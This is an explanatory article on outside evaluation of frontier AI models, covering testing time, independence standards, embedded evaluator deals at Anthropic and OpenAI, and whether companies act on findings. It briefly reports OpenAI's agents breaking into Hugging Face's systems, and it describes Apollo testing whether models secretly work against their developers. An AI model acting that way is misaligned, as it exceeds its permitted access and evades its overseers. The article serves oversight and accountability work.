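Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reported having four to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, had about a week.

Extra days increase testing time disproportionately, because evaluators do much of their work before they get a useful result. Suppose three evaluators need eight person-days to get their tests running on a new model. In four days they have 12 person-days, which leaves four for testing. In 20 days they have 60, which leaves 52, so five times as many days give them 13 times as much testing. With four person-days, they would probably run the tests they already had and find only obvious faults. With 52, they could repeat failed runs, read the transcripts and write new tests for whatever surprised them.

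Longer tests take up more of the company's staff time and may delay a release. The company may also change the model during testing, so that the evaluators test a different version from the one it releases. It could avoid some of these problems by giving them an early version to set up their tests on.

Access is much less useful without time to use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to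 understand. More days would have let the researchers check more of the reports, though probably still only a fraction.

### What counts as independent

An evaluator with plenty of access and time can still have reasons to soften the report. She may hope for another contract, a job at the company or an invitation to test its next model.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers details such as whether anyone on the team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator also needs enough technical access to assess the subject of its report. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard.

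In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies as "embedded" evaluators. More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
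2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security or privacy, and only within a time limit.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even if they publish them.
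5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The fourth condition covers a case that the first, on payment, misses. A company can pay the same fee whatever the evaluator finds and still hire a friendlier evaluator next time.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government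 sources.

The two companies also do other business with each other, and if that business is significant, the arrangement fails the letter's first condition. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a manager whose unit depends on Anthropic's money might still hesitate to publish a harsh report. The arrangement's main advantage is its size, since no nonprofit evaluator is likely to match $1 billion.

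METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced in October, is much more independent. METR uses its own funding. Six of its staff have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. It withholds customer data, confidential legal advice and, in most cases, the design of its models, because the evaluators may also work with its competitors.

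Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut, so readers know that something important may be missing. In its earlier report on four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

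Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. According to Clubic, Anthropic also wants them to be financially independent, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that the law gives bank examiners their access, while METR relies on an agreement with the company it assesses.

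### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
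| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One run at first; less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Activity inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

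Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. If an employee contacts the assessors without OpenAI's approval, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees are unlikely to report something embarrassing if OpenAI has to be involved first.

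Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he was also its technical contact for two outside evaluators and knows how such arrangements work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

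The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, and Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. But under the agreements, OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and four specialised organisations may notice more than one team would. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January, no outside evaluator appeared to have had full access to the internals of a leading closed model. Goodfire's work may come close to that level of access.

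### Can evaluators be independent of an industry they came from?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That covers direct payment but not friendships, former jobs or donors who own shares in AI companies. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, calling its case on misalignment far from adequate. This is some evidence against favouritism, but it can't show whether a team without such ties would have been even harsher.

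Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's checklist asks about current employment but not about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the team could still correctly answer "No" to the question about employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure of the talks, but another evaluator could have kept quiet and still passed the check. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

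He also points out that AEF-1 bars the company under assessment from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar the company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but Goodfire could continue the assessment. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

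Defenders of evaluators with industry ties usually reply that most people who know how to test these models learned it in or near the companies that build them. A reader's comment on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post that argues evaluators aren't independent, compares this to financial regulation, where people move between Wall Street and the agencies that supervise it. The commenter would rather see critics challenge particular decisions than infer wrongdoing from personal connections. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, makes a similar case for letting his auditing institute, AVERI, accept donations from non-executive employees of AI companies. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) quotes him as saying that such people "know where the bodies are buried".

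This argument supports hiring people with industry experience, but it doesn't justify weak disclosure rules. A former OpenAI engineer can work as an evaluator and still state when she left, what shares she holds and whether she is looking for a job. She also doesn't need a vote on the conclusions. Two American heart associations let experts with relevant ties to a company discuss medical guidelines, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. AI evaluators could do the same, for instance by having someone with recent ties explain how a training system works while others decide what the evidence shows.

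Even a fully independent team can mistake access for evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of embedded evaluation are useful. An evaluator who spends three months inside a company, reads its messages and comes away reassured has done an informal test with very good access. To turn that test into evidence, she has to state which claim she tested, what she searched, and what she would have expected to find if the claim were false.

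### Do companies act on the findings?

An evaluation can have independence, access and enough time and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines what happened after outsiders reported problems. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met its criteria for a significant risk.

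For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

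Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the problems, because a company that fixed a fault without crediting the evaluator would count as not having responded. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about security faults in particular. If they had silently fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the findings. Silent fixes and neglect look the same in the study's data, and to a customer deciding whether to trust the product.

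The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in aviation, medicine and finance. An evaluation agreement could require the company to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date and let the evaluator rerun the same test on the changed system. The second test would cost much less than the first because the evaluator would already have the tasks and scoring rules.
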